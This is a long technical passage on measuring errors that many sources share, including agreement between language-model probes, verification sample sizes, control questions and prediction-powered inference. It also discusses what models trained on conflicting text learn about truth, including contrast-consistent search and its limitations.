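The guarantee depends on each pair containing exactly one true claim. If both claims in a pair are true, two readers who accept both have made no mistake. The guarantee also requires each reader's verdict on both claims. An experimenter can ask a model for both verdicts, but an author who asserts one claim often doesn't mention the other.

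### Pairing different model families

Using models from different families might seem a good way to avoid shared errors. To see why it helped so little, we can write p_1 and p_2 for the probabilities that each reader accepts a false claim and ρ for the correlation between their errors. Then

FA = p_1p_2 + ρ · √[p_1(1 − p_1) · p_2(1 − p_2)].

The first term is the false agreement that independent readers would have, and the second is the extra amount due to correlation. In these experiments the two terms were roughly similar in size, so a small drop in ρ changed the total only slightly.

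| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The two types of probe differ in how researchers fit them to the activations. With one type, false agreement fell by about one percentage point across families, and with the other it rose slightly. Individual pairs of models varied far more, from about 0.5% to 29%. Choosing the least correlated pair can increase false agreement, because its members may be less accurate. On the short factual statements, that pair had a false-agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

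Reading a model's activations instead of its answers helped more, but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. With the mass-mean probes, false agreement was 9.1%, compared with 13.3% for the models' adjusted answers. The first term of the formula fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the second barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

### Why a coherent mistake leaves no trace

A reader who always accepts exactly one claim in each pair has a consistency floor of zero, however many errors it makes. Training a reader to be consistent can therefore remove the evidence of its errors without removing the errors. In the 100-pair example, suppose both readers flip in the four uncertified pairs, and training then makes each reader reject one claim in the six pairs where both had accepted both claims. The floor falls from 6% to zero whichever claims they reject, but false agreement stays at 10%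 if they reject the true claims and drops to 4% if they reject the false ones.

Logistic probes showed the first part of this effect. On all four datasets, training them on both claims instead of one reduced the share of false agreement that the floor certified. On the three datasets other than the short statements, the share due to shared flips rose from 12–17% to 23–30%. These figures are shares of the remaining errors, so they don't show whether the training changed the total number of errors.

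Other methods can find some of these hidden errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on examples of true and false agreement, then tested how often it ranked a randomly chosen false agreement as more suspicious than a true one. With mass-mean probes, it did so 82% of the time on its training dataset, but only about 64% of the time on new datasets. In some cases it did worse than chance. A simpler method, which flags claims that either probe is unsure about, scored 71% with mass-mean probes and 77% with logistic ones. It needs no further labels, but both types of probe had already learned from claims that people labelled true or false.

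Checking more logical relationships can expose more errors, but logic alone can't show that a consistent set of claims contains a false one. A biologist who said that human body cells have 48 chromosomes and sperm cells have 23 would contradict the rule that sperm carry half the usual number. But one who said 48 and 24 would be consistent, and so would a whole literature that made the same mistake. Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding truth-like signals inside language models, uses a similar consistency requirement and has the same limitation.

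## How much outside evidence is enough?

How much outside evidence is enough depends on what the reader wants to know. One verified claim is usually enough to choose between two mirror-image solutions. Estimating how often a shared belief is wrong takes several hundred verified claims drawn at random, or several thousand readings from a less reliable instrument. Both methods give only an average error rate, so finding out whether a particular claim is wrong takes evidence about that claim.

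All of this evidence has to come from anchors. An anchor is evidence about the truth of some claims that doesn't depend on the sources' shared belief, such as a measurement, a proof or an official record.

### One fact to choose the orientation

In the worked example with three independent sources, the reports fitted two solutions, a base rate of 0.3 with informative sources or a base rate of 0.7 with inverted ones. Suppose the reader verifies one claim and the result has probability p under the first solution. It has probability 1 − p under the second, so the check multiplies the odds of the first solution by p/(1 − p).

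Some claims are more useful to verify than others. Finding that a claim is false multiplies the odds of the first solution by 224 if all three sources deny it, but by 1.5 if only sources 2 and 3 affirm it. Verifying one claim picked at random leads the reader to the right solution 92.9% of the time.

Knowing the orientation doesn't show how much error the sources share. If the crowd got one claim right, it isn't always wrong, but it could still be wrong on 10% or 34% of claims.

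### A random sample to measure shared error

To measure the shared error rate, λ, the reader can draw n claims at random, verify them, and count how many the crowd got wrong. Estimating λ to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² · λ(1 − λ) / e²

verified claims. For a rate of 10% and a margin of two percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865.

| Shared error rate | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
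|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 20% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |

These numbers don't depend on how many sources the crowd has, and they are the same for a million claims as for a billion. A reader with no idea of the error rate can plan for the worst case, 50%. Fewer checks can be enough to show that a crowd is almost always right. If the reader checks 299 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

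The overall error rate doesn't show how far to trust a claim that the crowd affirms. In the earlier example of shared error, the crowd's belief was wrong on 10% of all claims, but on 20.6% of those it affirmed and 4.5% of those it denied. Estimating both rates to within two percentage points would take about 1,571 affirmed claims and 417 denied ones.

### Why a crowd counts as one view

If the reader can't verify claims directly, other fallible sources can help, provided that they don't share the crowd's errors. Sources that all report the same belief, B, count as one view, because however many there are, they can reveal at most B. The theorem about three views therefore requires two more views.

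In the earlier example, B affirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, like source 1 in the three-source calculation. If the two new channels behave like sources 2 and 3, the reader can use the same calculation with B in place of source 1. It recovers the base rate and the error rates of both channels and the crowd, except for the choice of orientation. As before, reducing the typical error in the base rate to 0.01 takes about 10,000 claims, and both new channels have to judge each one.

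One new channel with unknown error rates can be enough if the reader has two sets of claims with different base rates. Hui and Walter developed this design for medical tests. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) applies it to two annotators, splitting the cases into those a predictor scores high and those it scores low. When the design is applied to a crowd and a single channel, each must have the same error rates in both sets. A crowd that is reliable about geography but not medicine would violate that condition.

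### A channel with known error rates

One additional channel is also enough if the reader knows its error rates. Let Z = 1 mean that the channel affirms a claim. It affirms false claims with probability a and true ones with probability a + δ, where δ is its informativeness. Suppose that, once the truth is fixed, the channel's errors don't depend on what the crowd believes. Among the claims for which B has a given value, the channel's affirmations then come from two groups:

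P(Z = 1 | B) = a · P(Y = 0 | B) + (a + δ) · P(Y = 1 | B).

Since the two probabilities of Y add up to one, this simplifies to

P(Z = 1 | B) = a + δ · P(Y = 1 | B).

The reader can observe the left-hand side and knows a and δ, so

P(Y = 1 | B) = [P(Z = 1 | B) − a] / δ.

These two numbers connect belief to truth, and the crowd's reports don't constrain them at all. Hanada and Futami use the same correction, with a model's score in place of B, to check whether the model's stated probabilities match the truth.

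For example, suppose the channel is right 75% of the time on true and false claims alike, so a is 0.25 and δ is 0.5. Suppose also that it affirms 64.7% of the claims that the crowd affirms and 27.3% of those that the crowd denies. The formula then gives a probability of truth of 0.794 for the claims the crowd affirms and 0.045 for those it denies. Since the crowd affirms 34% of claims, the base rate is 0.34 × 0.794 + 0.66 × 0.045, or 0.30.

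The price of using a weak channel is a larger sample. If the crowd is wrong on 10% of claims, the channel disagrees with it on 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% of them. To recover λ, the reader subtracts 0.25 from the observed disagreement rate and divides by 0.5, which doubles any sampling error. The required number of observations is

n = 1.96² · q(1 − q) / (δ²e²),

where q is the disagreement rate. With q = 0.3, δ = 0.5 and a margin of two points, this is about 8,070.

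| Accuracy of the channel | Observations needed to place a 10% shared error rate within 2 points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 865 |
| 95% | 1,430 |
| 90% | 2,220 |
| 75% | 8,070 |
| 55% | 239,000 |

The reader also has to know the channel's accuracy precisely. If the reader assumes 75% but the true figure is 74%, they will estimate λ at 11.6% instead of 10%, however many observations there are. To keep this error below two points, the reader would have to measure the channel's accuracy on about 4,610 verified claims. Verifying 865 of the crowd's claims directly would take much less work. A weak channel is therefore useful mainly when its error rates are already known, or when the reader can measure them once and then use the channel on many subjects.

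Independence matters even more than precision. Suppose the channel is still right on 75% of claims overall, but on only half of the claims the crowd gets wrong, because some of the same things mislead both. It then disagrees with the crowd on 25% of claims, and the formula gives a shared error rate of zero.

### Control questions

Companies that hire crowds of online workers often include control questions, to which they already know the answers. Each worker can answer only a limited number of questions, so every control question takes the place of one whose answer the company doesn't know. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, work out the best number of control questions to use when workers estimate numerical quantities such as prices.

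In their model, worker j's answer to question i is

x_ij = μ_i + b_j + ξ_ij,

where μ_i is the correct answer, b_j is the worker's constant bias and ξ_ij is independent noise with variance σ². As with the error shared by a panel of judges, the answers alone can't determine the biases. A two-stage method first estimates each worker's bias from k control questions, and then subtracts it from that worker's other answers. If r workers answer each of the remaining questions, the expected squared error is

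(σ²/r) · (1 + 1/k).

More control questions reduce the second factor but leave fewer answers for the other questions, which lowers r. If each worker answers ℓ questions in total, the best number of control questions, k, is about √ℓ. For 100 questions, the exact formula gives nine.

A joint method estimates the workers' biases and the unknown answers together, so comparisons between workers also help estimate each worker's bias. It needs about ℓ/√n_t control questions per worker, where n_t is the number of questions with unknown answers. As n_t grows, this falls to one, needed only to fix the overall level. But the joint method is more sensitive to mistakes in the model. In a simulation where the workers had biases that the algorithm ignored, it needed almost half of each worker's questions to be control questions, and still did worse than the two-stage method.

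Control questions can correct an error that everyone shares, as long as the error is the same on every question. When 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, all of them tended to guess too low. A model that assumed each student's guesses were biased by a constant percentage did much better than one that assumed no bias.

The square-root rule doesn't cover shared errors that vary from claim to claim. We can represent them by adding a term s_i to every worker's answer to question i. A control question reveals s_i for that question only. For any other question, the reader can recover at best μ_i + s_i, and the expected squared error is at least the variance of s_i, however many workers and control questions there are.

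Yes-or-no questions have the same limitation. In *Cheaper and Better*, Li and Liu (2015) estimate each worker's accuracy as the share of control questions answered correctly. They assume that this accuracy is the same for every item and that workers err independently. In the example of shared error, enough control questions would show that each source is 86% accurate, not 95% as their agreement suggests. But if the reader treated nine such sources as independent, a claim that all nine affirmed would appear to have about a 1 in 5 million chance of being false, when the actual chance is 20.6%.

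Adding sources doesn't make up for a shortage of control questions either. If a thousand sources all answer the same ten control questions, the reader has 10,000 answers but only ten observations of whether the shared belief is right. There is a 35% chance that it is right on all ten, in which case the reader sees no sign of shared error.

### How many checks the crowd's reports can save

A reader who has verified some claims doesn't have to discard the reports on the rest. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), combines a small verified sample with a large set of cheap predictions. Its confidence intervals are valid however bad the predictions are. To estimate the base rate, the reader can use the crowd's shared belief as the prediction:

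estimated π = (average of B over all claims) + (average of Y − B over the verified claims).

The first average is very precise because it uses so many reports, but shared error biases it. The second average measures that bias. In the example, the crowd affirms 34% of claims and the verified sample shows that this is about four points too high, so the estimate is about 30%.

A later version of the method multiplies B by a weight chosen to minimise the sampling error. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when reports are plentiful, this reduces the number of verified claims needed to 1 − ρ² times the usual number, where ρ is the correlation between prediction and truth. In the example, ρ² is 0.60 and the best weight is 0.75.

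| Method | Verified claims needed to place the base rate within 2 points |
|---|---|
| Verified claims only | 2,017 |
| With the crowd's belief at full weight | 946 |
| With the crowd's belief at the best weight | 809 |

The factor 1 − ρ² limits any estimator that is unbiased in large samples. More sources can raise ρ² only until the reader knows B exactly, so in this example no number of reports can reduce the 809.

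The reports help much less with estimating how often the crowd is wrong. Using them in this way reduces the number of verified claims needed to measure λ to within two points only from 865 to 809. The number falls because the crowd errs more often on claims it affirms than on claims it denies.

Developers who use one language model to judge another's answers face a similar limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no correction method can reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, at which point 100 human labels combined with the judge are as useful as about 150 human labels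 alone.

Predictions that aren't random can also be useless. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) gives an example in which the prediction depends on how far a case is from the average but not on whether it is above or below. Its correlation with the quantity of interest is zero, so the best weight is zero and the prediction doesn't reduce the amount of outside evidence needed. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that reliable rankings require continued human judgements unless the judge is perfect.

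### An average doesn't locate the errors

Suppose the crowd has made 10,000 claims and is wrong on 1,000 of them. Checking 865 claims at random finds about 87 of the errors and misses about 913. The reader, who had thought a claim the crowd affirms was almost certainly true, now knows the chance is 79.4%. But that is still more than half, so the reader's best guess about every unverified claim stays the same, and a tenth of those guesses are still wrong.

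Additional evidence about a particular claim can change the guess. A claim that the crowd affirms has a 79% probability of being true. That rises to 92% if the channel that is right 75% of the time also affirms the claim, and falls to 56% if the channel denies it. A second independent channel of the same quality that also denied it would lower the probability to 30%, and the reader would then reject the claim.

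The reader could also measure the error rate separately for each subject, but 20 subjects would require about 17,300 verified claims instead of 865. A random sample can easily miss small subjects altogether. If a subject accounts for a share p of all claims, a random sample of n claims misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a subject that makes up one claim in a thousand, a sample of 865 has a 42% chance of missing it. The same factor appears in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), which studies how many correct labels are needed to choose among imperfect supervisors for a model in training. The reader can avoid missing small subjects by deliberately sampling them, but only after recognising that they might contain different errors.

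### Errors in the anchor

An anchor can itself be wrong. Li and Cai show that if the verified labels have an unknown bias, they identify only the truth plus that bias. The reader then can't separate the two, which is the same problem as with the crowd's reports.

For example, suppose the reader checks claims against a reference book that repeats some popular mistakes. The crowd is wrong on 10% of claims, and the book repeats the crowd's mistake on 4% of claims and makes no other mistakes. The crowd therefore disagrees with the book on only 6% of claims. After 865 checks, the reader's 95% interval for the shared error rate runs from about 4.4% to 7.6%. After 10,000 checks, the interval is narrower but still excludes the correct figure of 10%.

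Independent errors in the book have the opposite effect and make the crowd look less accurate than it is. If the book is wrong on a random 3% of claims, a crowd that is wrong on 10% disagrees with it on 12.4%. A reader who knows the book's error rate can correct for this with the formula for a known channel: (0.124 − 0.03)/0.94 = 0.10. The reader can't correct for the popular mistakes without knowing how often the book shares them, and learning that requires another anchor.

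### Claims that nobody can check

The sample-size formula assumes that the reader can verify any claim the random draw selects. In practice some claims are uncheckable, and the crowd may be wrong about them more or less often than about the rest. If the reader can check a share c of claims and finds an error rate of λ_c among them, the overall rate must lie between

c · λ_c and c · λ_c + (1 − c).

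With c = 0.6 and λ_c = 0.1, the overall rate lies between 6% and 46%. Checking more of the checkable claims can't narrow this range. To narrow it, the reader has to assume something about how the checkable and uncheckable claims are related.

Control questions may not be like ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends that control questions have highly certain answers and resemble ordinary ones in format. A fair test of a worker needs such answers, but requiring them tends to exclude the contested questions on which a crowd might be most wrong. Workers may also learn to recognise the control questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) notes that a company with only a small pool of control questions ends up repeating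 them, and workers flag them. Workers' answers to those questions are then weak evidence about their other work.

### Carrying a correction from seven countries to five

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested whether anchors from one group can correct a shared error in another. The "sources" were six language models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, from four families. Zerhoudi repeatedly prompted each model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen person from a given country, to estimate what share of people there would choose each option. Real surveys supplied the correct shares for 60 questions in 12 countries.

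Zerhoudi split each model's error into three parts:

e = ā + p + m.

Here ā is an error that all the models share and is the same in every country, p is a shared error that varies between countries, and m is an error specific to one model. The shared errors, ā and p, made up 58% of the error variance, and 65% of that shared variance was constant across countries.

To correct the constant part, Zerhoudi compared the models' average answers with the surveys in seven countries and calculated an offset for each option of each question. Subtracting these offsets in the other five countries reduced the average error from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. The correction did not change the disagreement between models, because it shifted all their answers by the same amount.

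The offsets worked only for the questions on which Zerhoudi had measured them. Shuffling the same offsets among questions with equal numbers of options raised the error to 24.6 points, which was worse than with no correction. The benefit also depended on how much of the error was constant across the seven calibration countries.

| Share of error that was constant in the calibration countries | Reduction in error in the other countries |
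|---|---|
| 26% | 1.9 points |
| 62% | 5.2 points |
| 86% | 12.3 points |

A researcher can therefore use the calibration data to predict where a correction is likely to carry over.

Comparing two countries cancels the constant error without any survey data. If the models overstate support for an option by 15 points everywhere, their estimate of the difference between France and Japan is unaffected. Disagreement between models was also a better warning sign for estimates of differences between countries. The models disagreed more on a bad estimate than on a good one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for estimates about a single country. But the country-specific errors remained. Among the differences that the data could settle either way, 63.7% of the estimates were off by more than ten points.

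Respondents in the seven calibration countries had answered the same questions as those in the other five. For a new question, a researcher would have no offset, and the shuffled offsets show that using one from another question can do harm. Zerhoudi also chose the 12 countries from those the surveys covered best. These data can't show whether the correction would work in a country where nobody has run a survey to check it against.

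## What do language models trained on conflicting text learn?

Language models trained on conflicting text can learn to favour correct statements, but mainly when the false ones are unpredictable. When false statements follow a consistent rule and are as common as true ones, models usually give both about the same probability. Models can also learn which kinds of source agree with the rest of their training data. Searching a trained model for truth without labels sometimes works almost as well as searching with correct labels. But the search can find something else, such as political stance, if that is more prominent in the model.

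### Each problem solved once correctly and once wrongly

In ordinary text, true and false statements differ in style, frequency and subject. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on data meant to remove these differences. The data contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, each wrong solution contained a random mistake, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

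For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong answer that the program generating the errors could have produced, which was 12 on average for random errors. The score is the correct answer's share of the total probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong answer)],

where the sum runs over the whole list. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%.

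| Model size (parameters) | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest model only modestly favoured the correct answer over random errors. A second set of problems gave nearly the same figure, 59.4%, and models with at least 12 million parameters showed the preference there. No model favoured the correct answer over the false rule's answer. The shares in this comparison were slightly below 50%, partly because the false rule gives shorter answers, which tend to receive more probability. Among answers of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

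Small models' low shares against random errors don't show that the models favoured mistakes. In a related test, Krestnikov trained models on correct solutions alone. The smallest still gave 36% of the probability to wrong answers, compared with 0.3% for the largest.

A model can still prefer correct answers when random errors outnumber them. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 36.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from copying frequencies. Frequency matters much more when the errors follow a single false rule. The model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

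Models also failed to favor true text over consistent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "Paris" became "Tokyo" and every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs scored the original higher in only 46–49% of pairs.

### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the preference

Studies of contradictory training data have usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one. This can make a model that only copies frequencies appear to favour the truth. For example, if such a model has learned that half of the solutions are wrong but can't predict which of 12 wrong answers will appear, it gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. Compared with any one wrong answer, the correct answer then has 92% of their combined probability.

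In the main experiment, Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the wrong answer that appeared in the training data, and the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer a 77.6% share. That is 27.6 points above chance, about three times the 9.0-point margin when the score includes all possible wrong answers. The correct answer won 87.4% of pairwise comparisons, which is 37.4 points above chance and exaggerates the preference about fourfold.

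This problem led Krestnikov to withdraw much of the paper's earlier evidence. In the first version, Krestnikov had argued that training favours the truth because a single correct rule is easier to compress than a collection of errors. The main evidence was that training on two competing false rules, instead of one, raised the correct answer's success in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%. But the correct answer's share of the total probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second false rule had only divided the other half of the probability among more wrong answers.

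Another experiment made a single false rule more complex by increasing its number of constants from 1 to 64. The correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared with the wrong answer in the training data, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all the answers the rule could have given. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models favour a false rule over the truth and that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors.

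Spreading errors over many different wrong answers can still help a reader who wants only the model's most likely answer. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a false rule. A majority vote likewise benefits when the wrong answers differ.

### Wrong answers that a model can predict

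Krestnikov's newer experiment keeps the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changes only how one is chosen for each training problem. In the easiest case to learn, the last digit of one number in the problem determines which of ten fixed amounts to add to the correct product. In harder cases, the choice depends on the sum of two or three last digits, or on all the numbers in the problem. The table shows results on new problems for models with 474 million parameters.

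| What determines the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem (the models never learned this pattern) | 54.8% |
| Three last digits | 48.8% |
| Two last digits | 49.2% |
| One last digit | 43.4% |

The difference between chance and one last digit persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, so predictability seems to matter more than the number of constants in the false rule.

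A model can give the correct answer less than 50% of the probability without favouring the false rule. Roughly a third of the probability went to wrong answers that the rule would not have selected. The correct answer still received 65% of the probability split between it and the wrong answer that the rule selects. The models may have been less sure of the arithmetic, and the two sets of training problems were not identical, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

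The models did give the correct answer more probability than the answer from one consistent false rule, which added the same amount to the first multiplication in each solution and left the remaining steps correct. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 55.6% of the probability, and the smallest model gave it 62.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it remains unclear which consistent errors a model will rate as less likely than the truth. The experiments also used far smaller models than companies sell, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

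### A hidden truth bit

In Krestnikov's data, each wrong solution appears by itself. False statements can also appear together, as they do in some news articles, which is another reason a model may distinguish them from true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues study this effect with artificial documents of four tokens, or symbols, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Each document lists a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute.

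A hidden variable T determines whether a document is truthful. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T is 0, and the generator picks both attributes at random. With 512 possible attributes, a random one is correct in only one of 512 documents on average, so the first attribute is almost enough to determine T.

Knowing T helps the model predict the second attribute. A model that ignores T can give the correct attribute a probability of only about ρ, and must reserve the rest for random attributes. Compared with a model that knows T, this costs log₂(1/ρ) bits on a truthful document and log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits on a false one. The average cost is

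ρ · log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) · log₂(1/(1 − ρ)).

Let T be whether a document is truthful. The entropy of T is one bit when half of the documents are truthful, 0.72 bits when 80% are and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Training therefore rewards inferring T even though nobody labels any document as true or false.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on documents, 99% of which were truthful. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, and at first predicted them even after a false statement. After about 7,500 batches, its activations began to separate true from false statements, and it became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false statement.

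In the simplified version that the researchers analysed mathematically, the model compares the attribute it reads with the one it has memorised. If they match, parts of the internal signal cancel, and a normalisation step then rescales the smaller total, which makes the next prediction more confident. If they don't match, the signal stays larger and the prediction becomes less confident. Without the normalisation step, no linear classifier could separate true from false at the first attribute.

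Models with two to nine layers behaved similarly when trained on short English sentences, also in pairs that were either both true or both false. In Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, a linear classifier could separate true from false statements about the languages people speak with over 95% accuracy. When false sentences preceded the question instead of true ones, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 4.5. Shifting the model's activations towards the average for true statements raised that probability again. These results fit the theory, but Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect large models to use exactly the same mechanism.

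### What if the false statements were fixed too?

Two features of the artificial documents help the model identify truth. The two statements in a document are either both true or both false, so recognising whether the first is true helps the model predict the second. It wouldn't help if the generator decided separately whether each statement was true. The false attributes are also random, so the true attribute is the only one that appears often with each subject.

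Ravfogel and colleagues did not test fixed false attributes, but we can infer from the same calculation what would change. Suppose every false document gives Lyon as the capital of France, and gives every other subject one fixed wrong attribute. Knowing T would save exactly as many bits as before, so training would still reward the model for separating the two kinds of document. But only their frequency would distinguish the true kind from the false kind.

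A collection in which Paris is the truth and 80% of documents are truthful would be identical to one in which Lyon is the truth and 20% are truthful. A model could learn the hidden bit perfectly in both, but the bit would show only which account a document follows. If the two accounts were equally common, even assuming that truth is more common wouldn't identify the true one. Krestnikov's main results for a single false rule agree with this inference, but training favoured the truth over one such rule, so real training can also favour one account for reasons outside this calculation.

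Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that false claims in real text are not uniformly random. Popular misconceptions fall between random attributes and a fully consistent alternative.

### Truthful personas

Authors are not all truthful about the same subjects, so a model needs some way to connect the truthful ones. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that truthful authors share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can use these features to group them into a "persona" and apply what it learns about one author to the others. The paper counts a text as truthful if it agrees with facts that most experts in the field accept.

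To test the idea, Joshi and colleagues further trained the model Alpaca on true answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to new questions rose from 39% to 74%, although the training facts were unrelated to the test questions. Training on false answers lowered the share to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

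The evidence from a different set of misconceptions is less clear. The share of truthful answers on that set rose only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, but training on false answers lowered it to 31%. Joshi and colleagues also warn that TruthfulQA contains superficial patterns, such as many questions whose correct answer is "no".

They then trained small models on arithmetic by several artificial authors. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, and each author mostly used one of the two for a given operation. When some authors were truthful about every operation, a model could predict that a generally truthful author would also use the true meaning of an operation it had never seen that author use. When different authors were truthful about different operations, the model did not generalize this way. It even predicted false answers for the most truthful author on an operation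 it had not seen that author use, because the most similar author in the training data used the false meaning.

Grouping authors doesn't reveal which group is truthful. In one of these experiments, two authors were truthful and two were not, and the researchers chose at random which meaning of each operation to call true. The model could learn the groups, but only the researchers' labels identified the truthful one. Joshi and colleagues note that real text may help identify the truthful group, for example through verdicts from fact-checking sites, which would serve as anchors if the fact-checkers had evidence of their own.

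The arithmetic models also represented both answers internally. Before a model wrote its answer, a simple classifier could read the true answer from its activations 92–100% of the time and the false answer 79–96% of the time, whichever kind of author the model was imitating. A model trained on conflicting text can therefore learn both accounts and when to use each.

### Learning which sources to trust

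Models can also learn more from sources that have been reliable in the past. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave historical figures random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases, such as "xyz" meaning Cleopatra, and on questions about them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training data, and definitions with the other never did.

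The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, without questions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first appeared in models with 1 billion parameters and increased with model size.

In a variant where the reliable tag was usually but not always right, the model learned more from that tag's wrong definitions than from the unreliable tag's correct ones. But when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a completely new tag worked even better than those with the reliable one.

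"Reliable" here means that a source agrees with other training data. In 1950, a textbook that wrongly gave the human chromosome number as 48 would have counted as reliable by this standard. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar dependence on the majority. When training texts conflicted, models learned more readily from formal texts with few spelling mistakes. The researchers could create new preferences and erase old ones by changing how often texts with a given feature agreed with the majority.

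Trained models can favour more credible sources, but they do so inconsistently. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently chose the trustworthy source. When *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contradicted Reddit, Llama 3.3 70B was 9 to 24 percentage points more accurate if *Britannica* came first.

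Adding a web address to each training document can help a model learn from less data, but this doesn't show that the model has learned which sites are accurate. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found similar gains from labelling documents by topic. The paper suggests that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may only learn to organise the documents better.

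### Searching for truth without labels

If a model represents truth internally, it might be possible to find that representation without telling the search which statements are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed doing this with contrast-consistent search (CCS). It works as follows:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for each version.
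2. Subtract the average activation for "Yes" from every "Yes" version and the average for "No" from every "No" version, so that the words themselves don't distinguish the two.
3. Train a probe that turns each activation into a probability, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises uncertainty, since otherwise a probe could score perfectly by always outputting 0.5.

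Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%.

CCS doesn't determine which of its two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two possible accuracies, which requires correct labels. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle identify the true group. A combined statement is false if either part is false, so joining a statement from each group should produce a statement that falls in the false group.

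### Why consistency is not enough

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS objective perfectly. For example, let h be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives two probabilities that always add up to one, so the objective's consistency term is zero. One of the probabilities is always zero, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe satisfies the objective perfectly even though its answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

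They also proved that any CCS probe can be altered to give any set of answers without changing its score. A search may not find such probes, because a linear probe may be unable to give those answers. The probe that the search finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

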